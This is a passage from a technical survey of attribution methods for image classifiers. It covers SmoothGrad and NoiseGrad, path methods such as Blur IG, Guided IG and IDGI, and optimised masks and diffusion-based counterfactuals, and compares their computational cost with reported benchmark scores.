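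In the one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. The expected gradient is thus the probability that a noisy copy lands below 1, which is Φ((1 − x)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At input 2 with σ = 1, this is Φ(−1), or about 0.16, where the plain gradient is 0. The jump at the kink disappears too. Between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01 the plain gradient falls from 1 to 0, but the smoothed one only from 0.504 to 0.496. (Some one-pass methods apply a closed formula of this kind at each gate instead of sampling.)

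More noise makes the explanation more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the gradient's length never exceeds G, the smoothed gradient changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit of change in the input. For the one-input network, that limit is 0.5/σ, and the smoothed gradient changes fastest at the kink, at a rate of about 0.4/σ.

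They also show that, as the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad converges to the coefficients of the best linear fit to the model's outputs on those copies. So forward passes alone could, in principle, give the same explanation. But a least-squares fit has no unique answer unless there are more copies than features, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features. In their worst-case bounds, the number of copies needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features for the linear fit, but only with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad.

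### Sampling error

At input 2 with σ = 1, each sample of the gradient is 1 with probability 0.16 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is √(0.16 × 0.84), or about 0.37. The standard error of the average is 0.37/√n. With 50 samples, that is about 0.05, a third of the value being estimated. Halving the error takes 200 samples. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) point out in *NoiseGrad* that this 1/√n rate does not depend on the number of dimensions.

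Sampling also adds noise, so two runs on the same image give different maps. At the kink, the standard error with 50 samples is 0.07, far larger than the 0.008 difference between the true smoothed gradients at 0.99 and 1.01. Using the same random draws for both inputs removes most of the sampling noise from the comparison.

It is less clear how much the extra samples improve a real explanation. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) tested a variant that multiplies each gradient by the distance between the original image and the noisy copy. They measured the area under a deletion curve, replacing the removed regions with random pixels. On the image classifier DenseNet121, the area was 21.7 with 10 samples, 21.3 with 100 and 21.1 with 200. The map's roughness fell proportionally more, from 1.55 to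 1.23 and then 1.16. Integrated Gradients scored 21.4 and 1.39 using 1,000 steps (50 for each of 20 random baselines), so the variant did slightly better on both measures with 100 samples, a tenth as many steps.

### Smoothing does not restore completeness

Multiplying the smoothed gradient by the input gives 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 in the one-input network, but the output rose by 1. More samples would not remove this difference. The blurred model's output also rises by 1, from −0.08 at the baseline to 0.92 at the input, so the scores are not complete for that model either.

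Even the 0.32 depends on a large amount of noise. If inputs range from 0 to 2, the recommended maximum of 20% of that range gives σ = 0.4, and the expected gradient is Φ(−2.5), or 0.006. About three out of four runs with 50 samples would return exactly 0. SmoothGrad helps with saturation only when the noise is large enough to move some copies out of the flat region. Bykov and colleagues think this often happens in real classifiers, because they found that 10 to 20% noise lowers accuracy substantially. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients near the boundary between classes, where the output changes steeply.

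Too little noise has almost no effect, because the copies stay in the same linear region of the network and have the same gradient. With too much noise, the copies barely resemble the original image. Goh and colleagues varied the noise level σ for their variant on DenseNet121, using 100 samples and normalised pixel values. The area was between 23.4 and 23.9 for σ up to 0.01, about 21.2 for σ of 0.3 and 0.5, and 23.5 for σ = 2.

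Choosing σ separately for each image reduced the area under the deletion curve to 19.6 with 150 samples. But the search for σ repeated the whole explanation for every value tried, and each trial also needed about 1,500 forward passes to compute the curve. The improvement is also partly circular, because the search minimised the same score used in the comparison.

### Adding noise to the weights

Bykov and colleagues introduced NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network instead of the image. It multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1, computes the gradient, and averages the gradients over M perturbed networks. To set the amount of noise, Bykov and colleagues increase it until accuracy loses 5% of its margin over random guessing, so a ten-class model with 98.5% accuracy would drop to about 94%. FusionGrad perturbs both the image and the weights, with less noise in each.

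The comparison of the methods used handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so the background carries no information about the class. Faithfulness here is the correlation between the summed scores of 32 random pixels and the drop in the network's output when those pixels are set to black.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
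|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

Localisation and stability improved far more than faithfulness. On ImageNet photographs, NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad had similar localisation scores (0.685 and 0.688) and FusionGrad scored higher, at 0.747, but no method's faithfulness correlation was above 0.05.

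A NoiseGrad sample takes more computation than a SmoothGrad sample because it needs a random number for each weight in the network, and a network usually has many more weights than an image has pixels. With 100 samples on a graphics processor, NoiseGrad took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad for plain gradients of ResNet-18, a fairly small classifier. On an ordinary processor, the two took about the same time because computing the gradients took up most of it.

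FusionGrad computes a gradient for each pair of noisy input and noisy model, so the two sample counts multiply. Bykov and colleagues find 10 of each sufficient, which makes 100 gradients. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, suggest about 50 of each, or 2,500 gradients. In that paper's localisation test on ImageNet classifiers, the plain gradient scored 0.641, SmoothGrad 0.704, NoiseGrad 0.686 and FusionGrad 0.709. At the suggested settings, FusionGrad needs fifty times as many gradients as SmoothGrad to score 0.005 higher.

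### Keeping the copies within range

Gaussian noise can push a pixel below black or above white. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, counted how often this happens with SmoothGrad at 20% noise. In 1,000 ImageNet images, 12.6% of the sampled pixel values were out of range, and every image had some. They blame these values for the speckle that remains no matter how many samples one averages.

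AdaptGrad gives each pixel its own σ, proportional to the pixel's distance from the nearer limit of the valid range. At the recommended setting, σ is that distance divided by about 2.24, which leaves at most 2.5% of a pixel's samples out of range. Each sample still takes one step. The drawback is that a pixel at a limit gets no noise. For example, if the valid range in the one-input network is 0 to 2, AdaptGrad at input 2 gives the plain gradient, which is 0.

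AdaptGrad's reported gains are mostly in appearance. Its maps were more concentrated than SmoothGrad's on all three image classifiers tested. On VGG16, for example, AdaptGrad scored 0.561 on a sparseness index, against 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient. A concentrated map is easier to read but can highlight the wrong pixels, and the paper has no deletion or infidelity test to check whether AdaptGrad's maps do.

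### Smoothing Integrated Gradients

SmoothGrad can average any attribution, including Integrated Gradients. With Integrated Gradients, the total number of steps is the number of noisy copies times the steps per copy, so 50 copies take 2,500 steps at 50 steps each and 15,000 at 300 steps each. GradientSHAP avoids this multiplication because each of its random draws takes only one step.

The combination mostly preserves the Integrated Gradients property that scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Each copy's scores add up to f(x + ε) − f(x′), so with a fixed baseline the averaged scores add up to f_σ(x) − f(x′). In the one-input network with σ = 1, this total is 0.92 instead of 1, whereas smoothing a single gradient gives 0.32.

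The measured benefit is modest for so many extra steps. On the pasted digits, Bykov and colleagues found that smoothing Integrated Gradients raised its faithfulness correlation from 0.343 to 0.351 and its localisation from 0.640 to 0.668, but slightly worsened its max-sensitivity, from 0.056 to 0.059. Yeh and colleagues found a clearer gain in stability, with max-sensitivity on ImageNet falling from 0.93 to 0.48, but infidelity hardly changed (0.24 to 0.23).

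### Does smoothing explain the wrong model?

One objection to SmoothGrad is that it explains the smoothed model f_σ rather than the network in use. If the network depends on sharp changes in individual pixels, smoothing hides that dependence, and two networks that behave differently can have the same map.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) define an "explanation gap" as the squared distance between the gradients of the real and the blurred model, summed over the data. The blurred model is usually inaccessible, so they estimate the gap from how much a method changes the average spatial frequency of the heat map, which is high for speckle. For a small ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104, compared with 0.007 for Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad's gap was smaller for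 ResNet-50 (0.017) and for a vision transformer (0.001), whose gradients vary less sharply to begin with.

They suggest smoothing the network itself by training it with a rounded version of ReLU. The plain gradient of such a network had a frequency of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network. It required only one backward pass and had no gap. This suits anyone who is training a model anyway, but it doesn't help explain an existing one.

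The explanation gap is measured against the plain gradient, however, which is reliable only for tiny changes to the input. At input 2 in the one-input network, smoothing reduces the infidelity for a change of 2 from 1 to 0.47, because the smoothed gradient predicts part of the drop. For a change of 0.1, smoothing slightly increases the infidelity. Whether smoothing makes an explanation less faithful therefore depends on the size of the change being explained.

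Yeh and colleagues prove a bound for the general case:

Infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity before smoothing

The average runs over the noisy copies. C₁ is small when the model's response to changes varies little between copies, relative to the size of the explanation's errors. C₂ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, and it is small when errors at different copies have opposite signs and cancel. Smoothing is guaranteed to help only when the factor in front is below 1, which requires C₁ to be under ¼. The theorem gives no such guarantee when the noise is heavy enough to change how the model responds.

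In their experiments with Input×Gradient, infidelity fell on all three datasets, though by very different amounts:

| Dataset | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 15.99 | 13.94 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.59 |

These results show that smoothing need not reduce faithfulness, but on ImageNet the benefit is almost entirely in stability. Lower infidelity also did not necessarily make the maps more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a picture and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to tell from heat maps which one each classifier used. Smoothing the gradient reduced its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, a difference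 of one answer in 32 and no better than guessing. Their accuracy was 88% with an explanation computed to minimise infidelity when either half of the image is removed.

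## Averaging gradients along other paths (Blur IG and its successors)

The straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through dimmed copies of the photograph. The darkest copies look like nothing in the training data, but their gradients count towards the average. Black pixels also get no credit. Starting from random noise instead can give them some, but the partly noisy images contain specks that the photograph lacks. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, blame such specks for false highlights around a starfish in one of their examples.

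Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG), replaces dimming with blurring. The path starts at an image too blurred to recognise, which gradually sharpens into the original. Gaussian blur only removes detail. As it increases, bright spots never get brighter and dark spots never get darker. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that no other blur has this property and also treats all directions and scales alike.

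### The blur path term by term

Let z be the original image. After blurring with strength α, the pixel at position (x, y) has the value

L(x, y, α) = Σₘ Σₙ (1/πα) e^(−(m² + n²)/α) × z(x − m, y − n)

Here m and n are the horizontal and vertical distances to the other pixels, and the exponential gives nearby pixels more weight. The blur's standard deviation, σ, is √(α/2) pixels. If F is the network's output, the attribution is

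BlurIG(x, y) = ∫ ∂F/∂L(x, y, α) × ∂L(x, y, α)/∂α dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

The first factor is the network's gradient for that pixel at the blurred image, so each blur level takes one step. The second factor is the rate at which the pixel's value changes with the blur. It depends only on the photograph and takes no network pass. Mathematically, it is a quarter of the Laplacian of the blurred image, a standard edge detector that is zero where the colour is uniform. In practice, software can subtract neighbouring blurred copies:

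BlurIG(x, y) ≈ Σₖ (gradient at the k-th blurred image) × (change in the pixel from that image to the next, sharper one)

Suppose a black pixel on a white background has the value 0.6 under the heaviest blur, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). As the image sharpens, the pixel's value falls to 0. If darkening the pixel raises the output, with a gradient of −1 throughout, its score is −1 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.6. On the straight line from a black image, it would score 0 because its value would stay at 0.

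Blur IG's scores add up to the network's output at the photograph minus its output at the most blurred image. The most blurred image therefore serves as a baseline, although Xu and colleagues present the method as needing none, and the user still has to choose the maximum blur. Blurring also requires neighbouring values, so the method suits images and sound but not, say, a table of unrelated measurements.

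With s blur levels, Blur IG takes s steps, the same number as Integrated Gradients with the same setting. All the blurred images can be computed in advance, so the steps can run in parallel. The user chooses s. The comparison in *Guided Integrated Gradients* used 200 steps and a maximum blur of σ = 35.

The spacing of the steps matters. In Xu and colleagues' examples, most of the evidence for a steel arch bridge appeared between σ = 6 and σ = 3, but most of the evidence for a Maltese dog appeared below σ = 3, where fine detail returns. With 200 equal steps in α up to σ = 35, only one blurred image has σ below 3. Equal steps in σ still put only 17 there. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, observed that the image sharpens noticeably only in about the last 10% of the steps.

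### What Blur IG gains

Xu and colleagues tested whether the blur path passes through more natural images. For 5,000 photographs, they recorded the last wrong label the classifier gave before the right one, and measured how far apart the two labels were in WordNet, a tree of categories. The average distance was 8.59 links for Blur IG and 9.17 for a straight line from random noise, a fairly small difference.

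They also measured localisation by the probability that a random pixel inside the object's box scores higher than one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Blur IG scored 0.738, against 0.710 for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and 0.729 with black and white baselines averaged. On 141 retina scans, where the target was signs of diabetic eye disease, Blur IG scored 0.831 and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scored 0.828, but Integrated Gradients did better on a second localisation measure.

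One example gives more direct evidence about the network. For a carton classified as "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of the carton. The classifier called similar containers without a printed label "water jug", so the label probably influenced the "eggnog" prediction.

Later test results are mixed on whether Blur IG is an improvement. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, compared the methods on eleven image classifiers with 200 steps each. Blur IG had a lower insertion score than Integrated Gradients on all eleven. In another test, they started from a blurred photograph, restored the top-scored pixels, and plotted accuracy against the compressed size of the image file. Blur IG did better on all eleven in this test. When they replaced file size with a measure of visual similarity to the original, Integrated Gradients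 did better on seven, Blur IG did better on three, and the two tied on one.

### Letting the network choose the path (Guided IG)

*Guided Integrated Gradients* attributes much of the speckle in Integrated Gradients to steep gradients that point away from the direction of the path. Along the straight line, the gradient was about ten times as large as the slope in the path's direction. The sideways parts of the gradient can add up on irrelevant pixels instead of canceling, because gradients at different points tend to be similar.

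Guided IG is designed to avoid these regions. At each step, it computes the gradient and considers only the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the photograph. It moves the 10% of them with the smallest absolute gradients towards those values. As in other path methods, each pixel's score is the sum over all steps of its gradient times its change in value.

This can remove real contributions along with noise. For example, let f = x₁(1 + x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). At the baseline, x₂ has gradient 0 and x₁ has gradient 1, so Guided IG moves x₂ first. The gradient of x₂ stays at 0 during this move, so x₂ scores 0. Then x₁ moves with gradient 2 and gets the whole output of 2. Yet setting x₂ back to 0 would halve the output. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂.

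Guided IG takes 200 steps in the paper's experiments, and each step depends on the gradient at the previous point. The steps for one image must therefore run in sequence, although several images can be processed in parallel. Guided IG needs about as much computation as Integrated Gradients with 200 steps, but a single explanation can take much longer.

The localisation scores below come from the same paper and were measured on Inception networks, with a black baseline for methods that need one. Anchors are points on the straight line; the path must pass through them so that it cannot stray too far from it.

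| Method | ImageNet | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector (no network) | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Plain gradient (one step) | 0.634 | 0.801 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |

Guided IG gains 0.057 on ImageNet without extra steps, more than the 0.021 that Integrated Gradients gains over a single gradient. But without anchors, Guided IG does worse on retina scans than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. The edge detector's score on ImageNet is also a reason to be cautious about the measure, since a map can score well above chance by tracing outlines in the photograph.

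Another experiment uses no human annotations. It scores pixels along a path from an image through two random points and back to the same image, and treats zero as the correct total score for every pixel. On three classifiers, the squared error of Integrated Gradients was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of Guided IG.

However, Guided IG is numerically fragile. Singhi and Kumari found that its heat maps looked starkly different on a GPU and a CPU. They also found that compressing the photograph as a JPEG changed Guided IG's maps more than those of Integrated Gradients or Blur IG. A likely reason is that a tiny difference in one gradient can change which pixels the method adjusts next, which changes every later point on the path.

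### Reweighting the gradients (IDGI)

Yang and colleagues leave the path alone and change what happens to each gradient. Their method, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), takes two neighbouring points xⱼ and xⱼ₊₁ on any existing path and divides the change in output between them in proportion to the squared gradients:

Score of feature i at step j = (gᵢ² / Σₖ gₖ²) × (f(xⱼ₊₁) − f(xⱼ))

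Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i at xⱼ, and the sum runs over all features. Yang and colleagues reason that only movement along the gradient changes the output, so the rest of each movement adds noise to the scores. IDGI uses the same steps as the method it modifies, plus at most one forward pass to compute the output at the end of the path. The steps can run in parallel on the straight line and the blur path, but not on Guided IG's path.

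IDGI's formula ignores how far each feature moved, and in which direction. Take the linear model f = 2x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives the obvious scores, 2 and −1. IDGI divides the total change of 1 in proportion to the squared gradients, 4 and 1, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The second feature gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI violates the linearity axiom, but reply that people usually want to explain nonlinear networks. That is a weak defence, because IDGI gets the sign wrong in a model where the correct answer is clear.

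IDGI also makes the completeness check useless for judging whether there are enough steps. The output changes at successive steps add up exactly to the total however few steps there are, provided no gradient is entirely zero.

The measured gains are nevertheless large. With 200 steps, IDGI raised the insertion scores of Integrated Gradients, Guided IG and Blur IG on all eleven classifiers. For Integrated Gradients on InceptionV3, insertion rose from 0.348 to 0.478 and localisation from 0.679 to 0.811. Singhi and Kumari repeated most of the tests on ten classifiers with 128 steps and mostly confirmed the improvement. The exceptions were small. On three classifiers, for example, IDGI slightly lowered Blur IG's insertion score.

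### Integrating over inner layers as well

*Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) integrates over the network's internal activations as well as the image. The double version, with two integrals, dims the image to 10 brightness levels. For each level, it computes the activations of the last layer before the classification head and scales those to 10 levels too. It multiplies each scaled set of activations by its gradient and averages the 100 results. The triple version also scales the activations of the layer before that, which makes 1,000 terms.

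For convolutional networks, these terms take less work than 100 or 1,000 full steps. In the double version, 10 images pass through the main body of the network, and the 100 scaled activations pass only through the classification head and back. The terms can run in parallel at each stage. Barkan and colleagues argue that a processor with room for all of them at once would take no longer than a single forward and backward pass, though it would still need more arithmetic and memory.

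Their results for the correct class on ResNet101 separate the effect of the layer from the effect of more integration. Scores are percentages:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 37.55 | 13.46 |
| Last layer only, 10 terms | 45.38 | 14.36 |
| Image and last layer, 100 terms | 48.05 | 12.82 |
| Image and last two layers, 1,000 terms | 48.53 | 12.16 |
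| Grad-CAM, one pass | 48.22 | 13.63 |

Most of the gain in insertion comes from moving to the last layer, which takes only 10 terms. Using ten times as many terms adds 2.67 points, and another tenfold increase adds 0.48. Grad-CAM, which also uses late activations and their gradients, needs only one pass to get almost the same insertion score as the triple version. The deletion results support extra integration more strongly, because the last layer alone does worse than Integrated Gradients and the double and triple versions do better. On a vision transformer, the double version improved both measures substantially over either single integral.

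### Following a learned generative flow

A generative model can supply a path whose intermediate images are less arbitrary than dimmed or blurred ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, use a rectified flow, a network trained to gradually turn random noise into images. To explain a classification, they run the flow backward from the photograph to find the corresponding noise image. They then run the flow forward from there, store the points along the way, and sum the classifier's gradients multiplied by the changes in the pixels.

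The method uses 50 gradients by default, which left an average completeness error of 5.3%; 200 gradients reduced it to 1.3%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method must also run the flow backward and forward, and the numerical solver determines how many evaluations this takes. Each evaluation runs the generative network, so the 50 classifier gradients are only part of the computation. By their account, the method is slower than Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad with a few samples, and computation time matters most for high-resolution images and large classifiers. The method also requires a trained generative model for the kind of image being explained.

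The flow has to produce its points in order, but the path does not depend on the classifier. Once the path exists, all 50 gradients can be computed together, and the same path can be reused for another class or another classifier.

On small CIFAR-10 photographs, the flow had a deletion score of 0.456 and Integrated Gradients had 0.670 when pixels were replaced with zeros (lower is better). On CelebA-HQ portraits, the scores were almost equal, at 0.184 and 0.188. A path from a diffusion model, another kind of generative model, did slightly better than the flow on both datasets.

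Zhang and colleagues then drew a straight line between the same noise image and the photograph, and compared it with the flow's curved path on a subset of CIFAR-10:

| Method | Deletion to black (lower is better) | Deletion to blur (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, usual baseline | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Flow path | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
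| Straight line, same noise image | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

The straight line was better on both deletion tests and only slightly worse on insertion, so the improvement comes from the baseline, not the curve. This fits the method's theory. If the flow moved noise to images with the least possible total effort, each path would be straight, and the method would be Integrated Gradients with a baseline chosen for each image. (IG2, covered in a later section, optimises such a baseline directly.) A user who has found the noise image could therefore skip the forward run of the flow.

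However, the choice of baseline depends on the generative model. When Zhang and colleagues trained the flow three times with different random seeds, the pixel rankings had an average correlation of only 0.66. A second round of training, which straightens the paths, raised the correlation to 0.88, but the main image comparisons used flows trained for only one round.

### Path or computation?

Plain Integrated Gradients, Guided IG, Blur IG and their IDGI versions all used 200 steps in Yang and colleagues' tests, so differences between them cannot come from extra gradients. These are the insertion scores on InceptionV3, where a single plain gradient scored 0.214:

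| Path | Usual weighting | IDGI weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.348 | 0.478 |
| Guided IG | 0.368 | 0.460 |
| Blur IG | 0.305 | 0.446 |

Changing the path moves the score by 0.02 to 0.04, sometimes downward, while changing the weighting of the gradients adds 0.09 to 0.14. With IDGI, the straight line had the best insertion score of the three paths on all eleven classifiers. Barkan and colleagues found even less support for the other paths in their tests, where Guided IG and Blur IG both had lower insertion scores than Integrated Gradients on all three convolutional classifiers.

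More steps on the same path don't help Integrated Gradients much either. When Singhi and Kumari went from 8 to 128 steps on InceptionV3, its insertion score rose by only 0.024, to 0.135. IDGI's score rose by 0.224, to 0.419, so it does need more steps, but with 8 it already scored about 0.195, higher than Integrated Gradients with 128. Neither method improved much beyond about 32 steps.

Path choice has measurable effects, especially on localisation, where Guided IG shows a clear gain on ImageNet photographs at equal computation. But the largest gains in insertion scores come from reweighting the gradients or moving to a late layer, neither of which requires a new path. Reweighting should still be treated with caution, because IDGI scores high on insertion but produces attributions with the wrong signs in a two-feature linear model.

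## Optimising an image for each explanation (counterfactuals and masks)

Every method so far scores the parts of the original image. A counterfactual explanation is a second image, close to the first, that the classifier puts in a different class. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) phrases the question as "what minimal change to this image would flip the model's prediction?"

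An attribution isn't enough to answer that question, because two networks can have the same attributions but different counterfactuals. For example, the redundant pair from earlier, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and a plain average, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, both return 1 when both features are 1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives every feature ½. Suppose the model changes its answer once the output falls to ½. In the average, setting x₁ to 0 is enough. In the redundant pair, that leaves the output at 1, and the two features have to shrink until they add up to ½.

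A counterfactual for a photograph also shows what would have to appear or disappear, and a user can test the model on the edited image. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) did this with chest X-rays in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. Many heart patients have a pacemaker, so a classifier can learn to detect the pacemaker instead of the disease. Weng and colleagues generated copies of the X-rays with the pacemaker added or removed and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. The average change was 0.36 for a classifier trained on data in which every diseased patient had a pacemaker, and 0.12 when only half had one. A SmoothGrad heat map highlights the pacemaker along with other regions, so an expert still has to work out whether the pacemaker mattered.

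So it makes sense to compare the computation needed for a counterfactual only with that needed for other counterfactuals. Optimised masks and IG², also in this section, produce heat maps, which one can fairly compare with attributions.

### The objective and the loop

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, set three requirements. The classifier must give the new image a high probability of belonging to the target class, the image must look natural, and it must differ from the original no more than necessary. For an original image x, a new image x′ and a target class c, one can write this as

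minimise over x′: −λ₁ log p_c(x′) + λ₂ d(x, x′) + λ₃ R(x′)

Here p_c is the classifier's probability for class c, d is a distance such as the sum of absolute pixel differences, and R is a penalty for unrealistic images. The λs set the balance between the three terms. The logarithm helps with saturation because its gradient is still large when the target's probability starts near zero, where the gradient of the probability itself is almost zero.

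The simplest way to solve this is gradient descent on the pixels. In each iteration, one forward pass through the classifier gives p_c, one backward pass gives the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel, and a small step against that gradient updates the image. The iterations have to run in sequence.

The optimisation has no natural stopping point. It may stop when the predicted class first flips, when the target class reaches a chosen probability, or when the budget runs out, and each rule gives a different image. Integrated Gradients, by contrast, approaches a fixed answer as the number of steps grows. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) compares two stopping rules for its method, DiME, described below. Ending the guidance at the first flip succeeded almost as often as the full run (97.3% against 97.9%), but the average probability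 of the target class was 0.65 instead of 0.92.

### Why plain gradient steps give adversarial noise

Without the realism term, the loop usually flips the prediction quickly and explains nothing. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the score is linear in the 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 colour image, with weights of average size 0.01. Shifting every number by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, would move the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. That is enough to change almost any classification, and nobody would notice the difference. The gradient gives the right direction for every pixel at once, so gradient descent readily finds such changes. The altered images are called adversarial examples.

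Augustin and colleagues saw this with an ordinary image transformer, whose gradients produced hardly any visible change. Classifiers with special training against adversarial examples do produce meaningful changes, but they are less accurate, and explaining one of them doesn't explain the classifier in use. The alternatives are to limit the changes the optimiser can make, or to add a generative model that keeps the image realistic. (PullbackAscent, which belongs with the soft pullbacks of a later section, changes the backward pass instead.)

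### Optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, limit the changes to blurring. They optimise a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 at each position, where 1 keeps the image and 0 blurs it heavily. The aim is to lower the score of the predicted class while blurring as little as possible:

minimise over m: λ₁ Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ × (roughness of m) + average of f_c(blurred image) over small shifts

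If deleting meant turning pixels black, the gradient of the score with respect to the mask would equal Input×Gradient before any deletion. Fong and Vedaldi therefore describe their method as iterated gradients. The later iterations can account for regions that act together. In the redundant pair, for which ablation gave the wrong answer, the best mask deletes both features as long as λ₁ is below ½. But an optimiser that starts with nothing deleted never finds this mask, because the output's gradient is zero at the start. Fong and Vedaldi start from a circular mask in the middle of the image, just large enough to remove 99% of the score, which also avoids this problem.

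Masks can become adversarial too. In one example, the optimiser drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it put sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the classifier had recognised. Blurring regions caused less of this than filling them with noise or a constant colour. The roughness penalty, the random shifts and the mask's low resolution (28 × 28 for the network GoogLeNet) are meant to prevent it. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), these devices are key to getting visually compelling masks. A mask's appearance therefore depends partly on them, not only on the classifier.

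One mask takes 300 iterations, as much computation as 300 steps of Integrated Gradients. Fong and Vedaldi compare this with 5,000 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. That is about 17 times as many iterations, but LIME needs only forward passes, while each mask iteration also needs a backward pass, so LIME takes closer to 8 times as much computation.

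The extra computation gives a claim that a user can check. Another method's heat map highlighted the rear bumper of a truck, but when Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box there, the probability the network gave to "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box placed according to their own mask lowered it substantially. Because the mask was optimised for this test, the result is stronger evidence against the other map than for the mask.

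The result still depends on λ₁, which balances the size of the mask against the drop in score. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes this trade-off by finding the best mask of a fixed area, then searching for the smallest area that reaches a chosen output. Each area tried needs its own optimisation, which multiplies the number of passes.

### Guiding a diffusion model

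A mask can only remove parts of an image. Adding a smile to a face or stripes to a horse requires a source of realistic detail, and most recent methods use a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each of a few hundred noise levels.

DiME, the first counterfactual method of this kind, adds noise to the photograph up to level 60 of 200, which destroys fine detail but keeps the overall layout. It then removes the noise one level at a time, using the classifier's gradient at each level to push the image towards the target class. Two further loss terms keep the result close to the original.

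Most of DiME's computation goes into removing noise, because the diffusion model works on noisy images and the classifier was trained on clean ones. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied the classifier directly to the noisy image, only 19.7% of the attempts flipped the prediction. DiME therefore runs the diffusion model all the way down from each noise level to make a clean image for the classifier. With t levels left, this takes one call to move down a level and t − 1 calls to remove the remaining noise. Over 60 levels, that adds up to 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 calls, which agrees with the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report.

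The classifier runs forward and backward only 60 times. Sending the gradient back through the whole chain of generator calls would take too much memory, so DiME approximates this step by rescaling the gradient at the clean image. If the prediction doesn't flip, DiME starts again with stronger guidance, up to three attempts in all. Weng and colleagues timed DiME at 12 hours and 10 minutes for 1,000 small portraits, or about 44 seconds each.

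DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, starts halfway through a 200-level schedule and estimates the clean image with a single generator call. To avoid adversarial changes, it adds a second classifier trained to resist them. At each level it takes the second classifier's gradient and, if its angle to the first classifier's gradient exceeds a set limit, rotates it to within that limit. Because the limit is below 90°, a small enough step in the new direction still raises the first classifier's probability for the target class.

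But there are many such directions, and the second classifier strongly influences which one DVCE takes. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients over 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. DVCE therefore rotated the gradient almost all the time, and the paper concludes that the resulting changes cannot be attributed to the first classifier alone. This is a serious defect in an explanation, because a realistic image may show what the second classifier responds to.

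### Cutting the calls to the generator

FastDiME, from Weng and colleagues, keeps DiME's loop but replaces the inner run with a one-step estimate. A noisy image is a known mixture of clean image and noise, so once the generator has predicted the noise ε, simple algebra gives the clean image:

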